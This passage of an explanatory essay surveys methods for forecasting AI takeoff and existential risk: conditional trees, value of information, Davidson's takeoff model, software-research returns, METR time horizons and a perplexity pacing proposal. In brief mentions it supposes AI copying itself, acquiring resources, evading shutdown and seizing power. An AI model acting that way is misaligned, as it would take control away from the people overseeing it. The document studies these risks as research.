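People usually choose conditions because they seem important. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find conditions that would change forecasters' minds. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Each interviewee gave a probability, then thought of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a given year, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best event, gave a new probability assuming it happened, and usually repeated the process for two later years. The result was a tree of events, each conditional on the ones before it.

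A separate team turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used their answers, along with rankings by people who knew the experts' views, to choose questions for a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts answered smaller selections of the questions.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief about the ultimate question. If U is the ultimate event and c is the event in the shorter-term question, the value is

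P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is how much using p instead of q improves the expected logarithmic score when p is correct. Someone already almost certain about U has little left to learn, so the researchers divide by the highest possible value, which is the value of learning whether U itself will happen.

One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like banking, voting or housing. If that happened, they would raise their probability of human extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The event was unlikely but would raise their estimate a hundredfold, so the question had 25% of the maximum value for them.

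These are some of the superforecasters' average scores:

| Question | Origin | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting or housing | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 1.68% |
| An AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | Forecasting platforms | 0.27% |
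| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | Forecasting platforms | 0.14% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison favours the interview questions because most of them had passed a filter based partly on quick answers from the same eight superforecasters, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. A single respondent also accounts for most of the score of each of the top two questions. The scores measure only how much people say they would change their minds. The researchers posted four of the best questions on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), paired with the question about extinction.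 Once the 2030 questions resolve, the researchers could ask the original participants again to see whether their beliefs moved as predicted.

Answering conditional questions may change forecasters' beliefs. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters assigned probabilities to all 16 combinations of four events. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey. Two of them accounted for the rise, and McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the exercise or news from the months between the surveys changed their minds.

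### Questions that would bring people together

An informative question doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues measure the reduction in disagreement separately, with the value of discrimination. They define the disagreement between two people with probabilities a and b by combining D(a, b) and D(b, a), then calculate the expected reduction once the answer is known.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 17% chance that world output will grow by 30% in some year before 2050, and a believer gives 59%. They consider two events that could happen by 2035.

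| Event | Forecaster | Chance of the event | Chance of 30% growth if it happens | If it doesn't | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best researchers | Sceptic | 10% | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| AI matches the best researchers | Believer | 70% | 80% | 10% | 34% |
| Robots become cheaper than workers | Sceptic | 50% | 19% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Robots become cheaper than workers | Believer | 50% | 89% | 29% | 30% |

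An answer to the question about AI researchers would remove the whole disagreement, because the two people agree about what would follow from the event and differ only on whether it will happen. The question about robots is almost as informative for the believer, but its value of discrimination is negative, with expected disagreement growing by 59%. If robots become cheap, the believer moves to 89% and the sceptic barely moves. Since both give cheap robots the same probability, the gap between their later answers must still average 42 percentage points.

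Economists' disagreements about AI seem more like the one about robots. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by source. Differences over what would happen within a given AI scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total, and differences over which scenario was likely accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. Learning how fast AI improves would therefore leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

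But vague conditions make this result less certain. The rapid scenario combines research, creative work and robotics, so two economists could accept the same condition while imagining different AI systems. Many assumed faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics. The researchers also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, because they had collected full distributions only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. With only two levels of AI progress, some disagreement about how capable AI will be gets counted as disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small because the economists' written reasons suggest a broadly shared picture of each scenario.

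### Conditions that never occur

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. In October 2025, Metaculus still displayed a 53% forecast of existential risk if AGI arrived between October 2022 and the end of 2024, although no AGI had arrived in that period.

Forecasters who anticipate this have little reason to work on unlikely conditions. *Replication Markets (2020)* proposes a remedy for markets on whether scientific results would hold up if someone repeated the study. If organisers choose 5% of studies at random to repeat, they can multiply the payoffs on those by 20. A bet on any study then has the same expected payoff as if someone were certain to repeat it. This works because the organisers can choose at random which studies to repeat, but nobody can choose at random when AGI arrives.

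Conditional markets create another problem when someone uses them to make decisions. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions (2024)* describes markets that run one forecast for each option and cancel all trades on the options not chosen. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two AI policies has the higher market probability of preventing a disaster. The market correctly gives policy A 80%. It gives policy B 30%, but one trader knows that the true figure is 60%. The trader can profit from that knowledge only if the government chooses B. They could therefore push A's price below B's, and the government would adopt the worse policy. This would cost the trader nothing, because the market would cancel the trades on A. *Carroll Mechanisms (2026)* reports that Othman and Sandholm showed that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can gain this way in some types of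 decision market.

Even without money at stake, people find conditional forecasts hard. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study often began with incoherent answers. For example, someone might give a 50% chance to an event, a 4% chance of extinction if it happens, and a 1% chance of extinction overall, when the first two numbers imply an overall chance of at least 2%. The survey software caught such errors and prompted people to revise. However, there is little evidence about how accurate even coherent conditional forecasts are.

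### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast describes the worlds in which an event happens, which may differ from other worlds in many ways. The Metaculus forecasts put existential risk at 40% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029 and 29% if it arrives in the 2030s. This difference could partly reflect how hard AGI is to build. If it is easy to build, it might arrive early, and takeoff might also be fast and dangerous. A law that delayed AGI would not make it any harder to build, so it might not cut the risk by the full 11 percentage points. Delay might still help by giving researchers more time, but the two forecasts don't show by how much.

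Statisticians write the conditional probability of Y as P(Y|X), and the probability of Y after someone deliberately brings about X as P(Y|do(X)). The conditional trees show how much the two can differ. One question was whether, by 2070, the world would still have no AGI that met several tests of ability and alignment. Assuming there would be no such AGI, the experts became more worried, while the superforecasters became less worried on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the condition as a sign that no AGI would exist at all. Destroying an aligned AGI would also make the condition true, but nobody would expect that to make people safer.

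The same difficulty affects estimates of jobs lost to AI. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was that 59.2% of adults would be in the labour force under the slow scenario and 55.0% under the rapid one. Karger and colleagues multiply the gap by 270 million adults and round the result down to about 10 million jobs. They warn that worlds with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate the effect of AI.

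### Forked worlds

In a simulation, researchers can run the world both with and without a change. ForecastBench-Sim, the benchmark based on the strategy game Freeciv, does this by saving a game and continuing it more than once. Lee and colleagues copied games at turn 60, changed one thing in the copy, and let the computer players continue. In one experiment they made a civilisation a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Forecasters predict what will happen after the change, and the altered game shows whether they were right.

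Civilisations that became republics on their own might already have been ahead in technology, and might have prospered under any government, so comparing them with others would not show the effect of making a civilisation a republic. Lee and colleagues plan to measure such ordinary conditional probabilities from a large collection of games, which would show how often forecasters confuse them with the effects of an intervention.

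All nine language models compared gained from the interventions on average, by between 0.013 and 0.062. The researchers also checked whether conditional wording alone changed the forecasts of Claude Opus 4.5. When the condition described no real change, the model's Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 with no condition. When the condition was a switch to a republic, the score was 0.360. The model was therefore responding to the content of the condition, though this control doesn't show that it responded correctly.

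A simulator can also run the same starting position many times with different random events. Researchers could then compare a forecast of 70% with how often the predicted outcome happened in, say, 1,000 games. Lee and colleagues haven't done this yet, and they describe their two interventions as demonstrations. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so a forecaster who predicts their reactions well may do much worse with governments and companies that adapt.

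## Can takeoff be described by measured quantities?

Researchers can describe much of takeoff with numbers, such as the years between two levels of automation, the returns to software research and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. People can compare forecasts more precisely with these numbers than with the words "fast" and "slow". But each number covers only part of takeoff, and between 2023 and 2025 progress stalled by some measures and sped up by others.

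### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can readily automate 100%. His model gives a median of about 3 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

The length depends on how much harder the second system is to build and how quickly developers improve. Davidson measures both in "effective compute", the amount of computation that goes into training a system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation a system needs, effective compute doubles. His best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes

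ln(10,000) / ln(g) years.

Davidson thought g would probably be more than 5 and could be as high as 100. Takeoff would last 5.7 years if g were 5 and 2 years if it were 100.

Takeoff can last less than a year even if progress is continuous, as it is in this calculation, provided the gap is small. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and an AI model three times as large would take about ten times as much computation to train. If the gap were only tenfold, effective compute growing 100-fold a year would close it in six months. Davidson gave about a 15% chance of a takeoff lasting under a year even without any discontinuity.

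The gap could also be far larger than 10,000-fold, because AI may be much better suited to some tasks than others. Machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, but the methods that achieved this don't come close to automating everything.

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gives short takeoffs a higher probability than the model does. His probabilities also depend on which tasks he counts.

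| Takeoff lasts less than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

He expects AI to automate its own research before it automates the wider economy. AI research would then already be speeding up by the time AI can do 20% of all economic tasks, which would make takeoff shorter.

Davidson also separates capability takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effects grow. He thought that if AI did what its developers intended, it would take about 10 years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, because businesses adopt technology slowly, workers resist replacement, and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions. If AI instead seized power, its impact could grow much faster than its abilities.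 Tests based on economic output, such as Christiano's doubling criterion, measure only impact.

Davidson's interval is a length of time, but nobody counts the tasks that AI could readily automate. Someone would have to judge when the share had passed 20%, much as a panel would have to judge when AGI had arrived. His takeoff forecast also depends on his timeline for AGI. His median estimate of the computation needed for AGI was 10³⁶ operations. With a median of 10³¹, he would have put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at 40% rather than 25%. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data moves his model's date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

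### Returns to software research

Once AI can do all AI research, it could keep improving its own software without new chips. This progress could speed up because better AI does more research, or slow down because each improvement is harder to find than the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare these two effects using a number, r, called the returns to software research. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

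If R is the total research effort and S is software efficiency, then S grows in proportion to R^r. Each doubling of S therefore requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But with the same chips and software that is twice as efficient, AI also does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

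times as long as the last. The table counts time in units of the first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 | About 21,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 11.8 | 53 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 8.7 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The value r = 1 is a real dividing line, unlike a cut-off of two years or 15% growth, which somebody had to choose. Progress slows down if r is below 1. If r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, about 31 units for r = 1.05. Real software can't improve without limit, so r would have to fall eventually.

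Whether r is above or below 1 matters much less over the first ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient. If the first doubling takes two months, all ten take 17 months at r = 1.05 and 24 months at r = 0.95. People would have trouble telling the two cases apart for the first year. At r = 2, which is also above 1, ten doublings would take less than seven months. Someone who knew only that r was above 1 would know that progress would accelerate, but not whether they had months or years to prepare.

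#### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software has improved in several areas of computing with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They concluded that r is probably above 1, which would mean that progress accelerates.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less confident at the end of 2025. It modeled how much AI speeds up research, and whether improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, would be enough to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which the formula gives for r of about 0.8. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. In the group's previous model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to r of about 2.1. These conversions are rough because a doubling of research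 speed isn't the same as a doubling of software efficiency.

Estimates from past data may also be too high. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Developers have been increasing their computing power every year, so part of the apparent improvement in software comes from having more chips. That part would disappear during a takeoff driven by software alone.

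Davidson illustrates this with invented figures. A developer trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with better algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the developer ran the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones could match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, though when r is close to 1, a modest correction can reverse the answer to the yes/no question. If research effort had tripled over the same year, r would be about 1.1 (ln 3.3 / ln 3) by the first method and about 0.8 (ln 2.5 / ln 3) by the second.

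#### Limited computing power

A more serious objection is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If a million automated researchers shared the chips that a thousand people used before, they might spend most of their time waiting. Training each new generation of AI could also take months. Eth and Davidson accept that both problems would slow progress but think developers could work around them, since better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

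The objection is that the formula for r wrongly assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research output. Suppose that doubling the labour raises research output by only 40%. Each doubling of software would then take 2^(1/r)/1.4 times as long as the last, and progress would accelerate only if r were above about 2.1. Two people can therefore agree on the value of r measured from the past and still disagree about whether progress would accelerate.

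### Task length

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% in a stricter version.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which makes the trend easy to extrapolate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, down from their previous estimate of 5.5 months.

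A time horizon measured in hours of human work is easier to understand than a benchmark score, but it doesn't show when takeoff starts. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 post, Kokotajlo asked whether an AI that automates all coding would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, growing from one month to 100 years takes about 10 doublings, or 3.4 years.

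The doubling time may not stay constant. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the AI Futures Project expects the horizon's growth to become faster than exponential. Critics disagree about how much faster. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this assumption could move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

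Kokotajlo also points to problems with the measurements. The people METR timed on the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those it timed on the shorter ones. The curve-fitting method can lower a model's estimated time horizon when the model gets better at some tasks. Longer tasks also cost more to build and time, so METR may not be able to keep measuring the trend just when people most want to know whether it is accelerating.

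### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project combines several of these quantities in one model, which divides progress into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, at which point the AI can do all AI research. In the third, AI improves itself up to superintelligence, which means that at virtually every cognitive task, its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional.

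With Eli Lifland's settings, the model, which he co-wrote, gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the rest of the economy. These numbers can't be compared directly with Davidson's, because an automated coder may appear well before or well after AI can do 20% of economic tasks.

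The authors revised their forecasts several times in 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), also reduced the model's reliance on time horizons and added forecasts based on AI revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

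A simple version of the uplift forecast needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

or until May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 would add less than four months, so this forecast is much less sensitive to its end point than the one based on time horizons. The starting point is less certain. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4.

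All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but their own forecasts still differed. Halstead's median date for an automated coder was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of no automated coder until after October 2070.

### New evidence in November 2026

The forecasts changed again after METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that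 large by November.

Lifland and colleagues now think that AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Even people who saw that material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

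People also draw different conclusions about takeoff from the same estimate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will automate AI research from whether progress would then accelerate. He thinks the evidence for an earlier date is strong. To assess acceleration, he breaks the feedback loop into three steps.

| Step | Davidson's conclusion |
|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
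| More labour increases the total research effort | Slightly stronger, but computing power may still limit it later |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A bit stronger than he thought |

Limited computing power matters at the second step. Anthropic's progress doubled although its training compute did not start growing faster, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without extra chips. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that takeoff may or may not accelerate, and is less confident that it will than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Dividing the loop into steps hasn't produced agreement, but it shows that testing how much research AI can do with a fixed number of chips would be more informative than another estimate of the present speed-up.

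### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. This describes how sudden progress is rather than how long takeoff lasts. Researchers can use the measure to compare very different technologies, but the size of a jump can depend greatly on which past trend they extend.

Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every year from 1 to 16, then reaches 64 the next year. Someone who expected the doubling to continue sees two years' progress in one, a jump of one year. Someone who drew a straight line through 8 and 16 expected a gain of 8 a year, so they see the rise of 48 as six years' progress in one, a jump of five years.

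The choice of measure also affects whether AI seems to be speeding up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI had to put time horizons on a logarithmic scale to test for a change, because any exponential trend seems to accelerate all the time on an ordinary scale.

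A ceiling on test scores can have the opposite effect. Errors in the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, make it almost impossible to score much above 93%. Scores went from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to Understanding AI. The average yearly gain fell from 14 percentage points to 2. Measured by the gap to 93%, the slowdown was much milder, since the gap halved about once a year before 2023 and about every 19 months afterwards.

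### When small improvements look sudden

A smooth improvement can also look like a jump when a task has many steps. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a 50-step task with probability p⁵⁰. It succeeds 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy per step and 60% of the time at 99%.

The table shows a hypothetical AI whose error rate per step falls by the same proportion every year, which makes it ten times lower every two years.

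| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 96.8% | 20% | 22 |
| 2 | 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 85% | 219 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Accuracy per step seems to level off after year 2. Success on the 50-step task rises from almost zero to above 50% in two years, then more slowly. The last column, which resembles METR's time horizon, roughly triples every year. Depending on which column they looked at, someone could describe the same progress as slowing, sudden or steadily exponential.

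Researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo similarly argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that measures giving partial credit showed steadier improvement.

The jump is still real for a company that needs all 50 steps done, which would have no use for the AI in year 0 but might rely on it in year 2. Someone could have predicted this change by tracking errors per step, but would have had almost no warning from tracking only finished tasks. When Christiano expects smooth progress and Yudkowsky expects a sudden change, they may partly be describing different measures. They would still disagree if Yudkowsky thinks the error rate itself will drop suddenly.

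### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare language models by their perplexity, which measures how well they predict text they have not seen before. This measure could apply to every language model. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Loss is therefore a logarithmic score, like the one Metaculus uses for forecasts, applied to text.

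overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over pieces of text.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

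Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. But loss doesn't show what those abilities will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki wanted to use the measure to control the pace of development. Developers would agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of such limits, and developers would need proof of adequate safeguards to pass each one. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman didn't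 say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

The main objection is that loss measures only pretraining. Models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and learn from the results. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, although its models improved greatly. Over the same period, progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed as measured by Epoch AI's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly since GPT-5.3.

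Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. As Lorica summarises the argument, a limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

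Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into pieces differently and test their models on different data. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that even the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concluded in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that limiting perplexity would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development. One of their worries is that developers could game the measure, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would understate its abilities. A loss curve can describe takeoff fairly while nobody has a reason to distort it, but become a poor record of progress when a company's permission to train its next model depends on it.

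A limit would also turn a continuous measure back into a yes/no question. If developers agreed on a limit of 0.70, a model at 0.71 would be allowed and one at 0.69 would not, even if the first had been trained with far more reinforcement learning and could do more. Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, which would reduce this problem.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measurements: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. The first is close to Davidson's interval for AI research, and unlike loss, it would rise if reinforcement learning made models better researchers. But measuring it requires deciding how much human supervision is allowed before the work no longer counts as AI's own.

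## Do disagreements shrink when the questions improve?

Better questions have removed some disagreements about AI, mainly those that came from people using the same words differently. When people expect different futures, better questions have mostly clarified the disagreement without reducing it. In one of the most thorough attempts, 22 people spent eight weeks looking for questions that would reduce their disagreement about AI risk. The answer to the best question they found should close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

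### Three kinds of dispute

In a verbal dispute, people expect the same events but describe them differently. Replacing the disputed word with something measurable shows whether a dispute is verbal. If one person calls takeoff fast and another calls it slow, but both expect 30 months to pass between the same two systems, they disagree only about the word.

People can also give the same answer to a question and still disagree. The two forecasters who both gave a 50% chance to a takeoff of less than 24 months disagreed about the chance of one of less than three months. Asking about more thresholds reveals this kind of disagreement. When people agree on how likely an event is but disagree about what would follow from it, a conditional question is needed to find the disagreement. METR's pilot survey asked such questions, including how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change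 if AI got particular results in evaluations.

If people accept the same definitions and understand each other's arguments but still give different forecasts, they have a real difference in beliefs. Nobody can be completely sure that a disagreement is of this kind, because two people can accept the same written definition and picture different events.

### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It addressed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not the speed of takeoff. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

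The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp in which they had to summarise each other's views.

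The concerned camp's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well either. By the end, each camp could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other camp used. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, because people may be able to summarise an argument before they understand it.

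Under a milder definition of catastrophe, the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups narrowed as a ratio but widened in percentage points. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median 1%. That is a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe, but the difference grew from 20 to 31 percentage points. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the report's focus on extinction possibly misleading.

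### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the risk. They turned the best into 33 questions that took forecasters about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. All but one were due to resolve by about 2030.

The last column of the table shows how much disagreement should change, on average, once the answer is known. Each figure is the median value of discrimination, the same kind of measure used in the conditional trees study, across the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

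| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | −1.4% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | −0.1% |
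| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | +5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | +10.3% |

The question about evaluators was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, but answering it wouldn't bring them to agreement. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example pair, the sceptic starts at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of about 23 percentage points. If evaluators find these abilities, the concerned participant moves to 30.5% and the sceptic hardly moves, so the gap grows to about 30 points. If they don't, the concerned participant falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. The gap shrinks on average only because a No is more likely.

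That average depends on whose probability of a Yes is used. The concerned participant's is 31.5%, and at that probability their later forecasts average 22.9%. This is the same as their starting forecast, because a coherent forecaster can't expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. Rosenberg and colleagues find some convergence because they use a compromise between the pair's probabilities, about 22%. The crux therefore narrows the gap, on average, only to the extent that the concerned participant has overestimated the chance of a Yes.

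Economic growth, which people often use to define takeoff, made a poor crux. Learning whether US growth had averaged 4% would not change the median participant's view of the risk in either camp. The camps did disagree about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year. The highest probability any sceptic gave was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned camp was 15%. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Across both camps, it would make ten people more worried, eight less worried and four neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close. Resolving the growth question could therefore leave people further apart about the danger.

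Asking only how likely an event is can hide a disagreement about how much it would change the risk. On another question, both camps gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a theoretical solution. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%.

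For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters became much more worried, and the concerned camp would if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. Most sceptics would ignore the alignment researchers, so that question would widen the typical gap between the camps. Clearer resolution criteria can't settle the part of the disagreement that is about whose judgment counts as evidence.

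#### How far to trust the 5%

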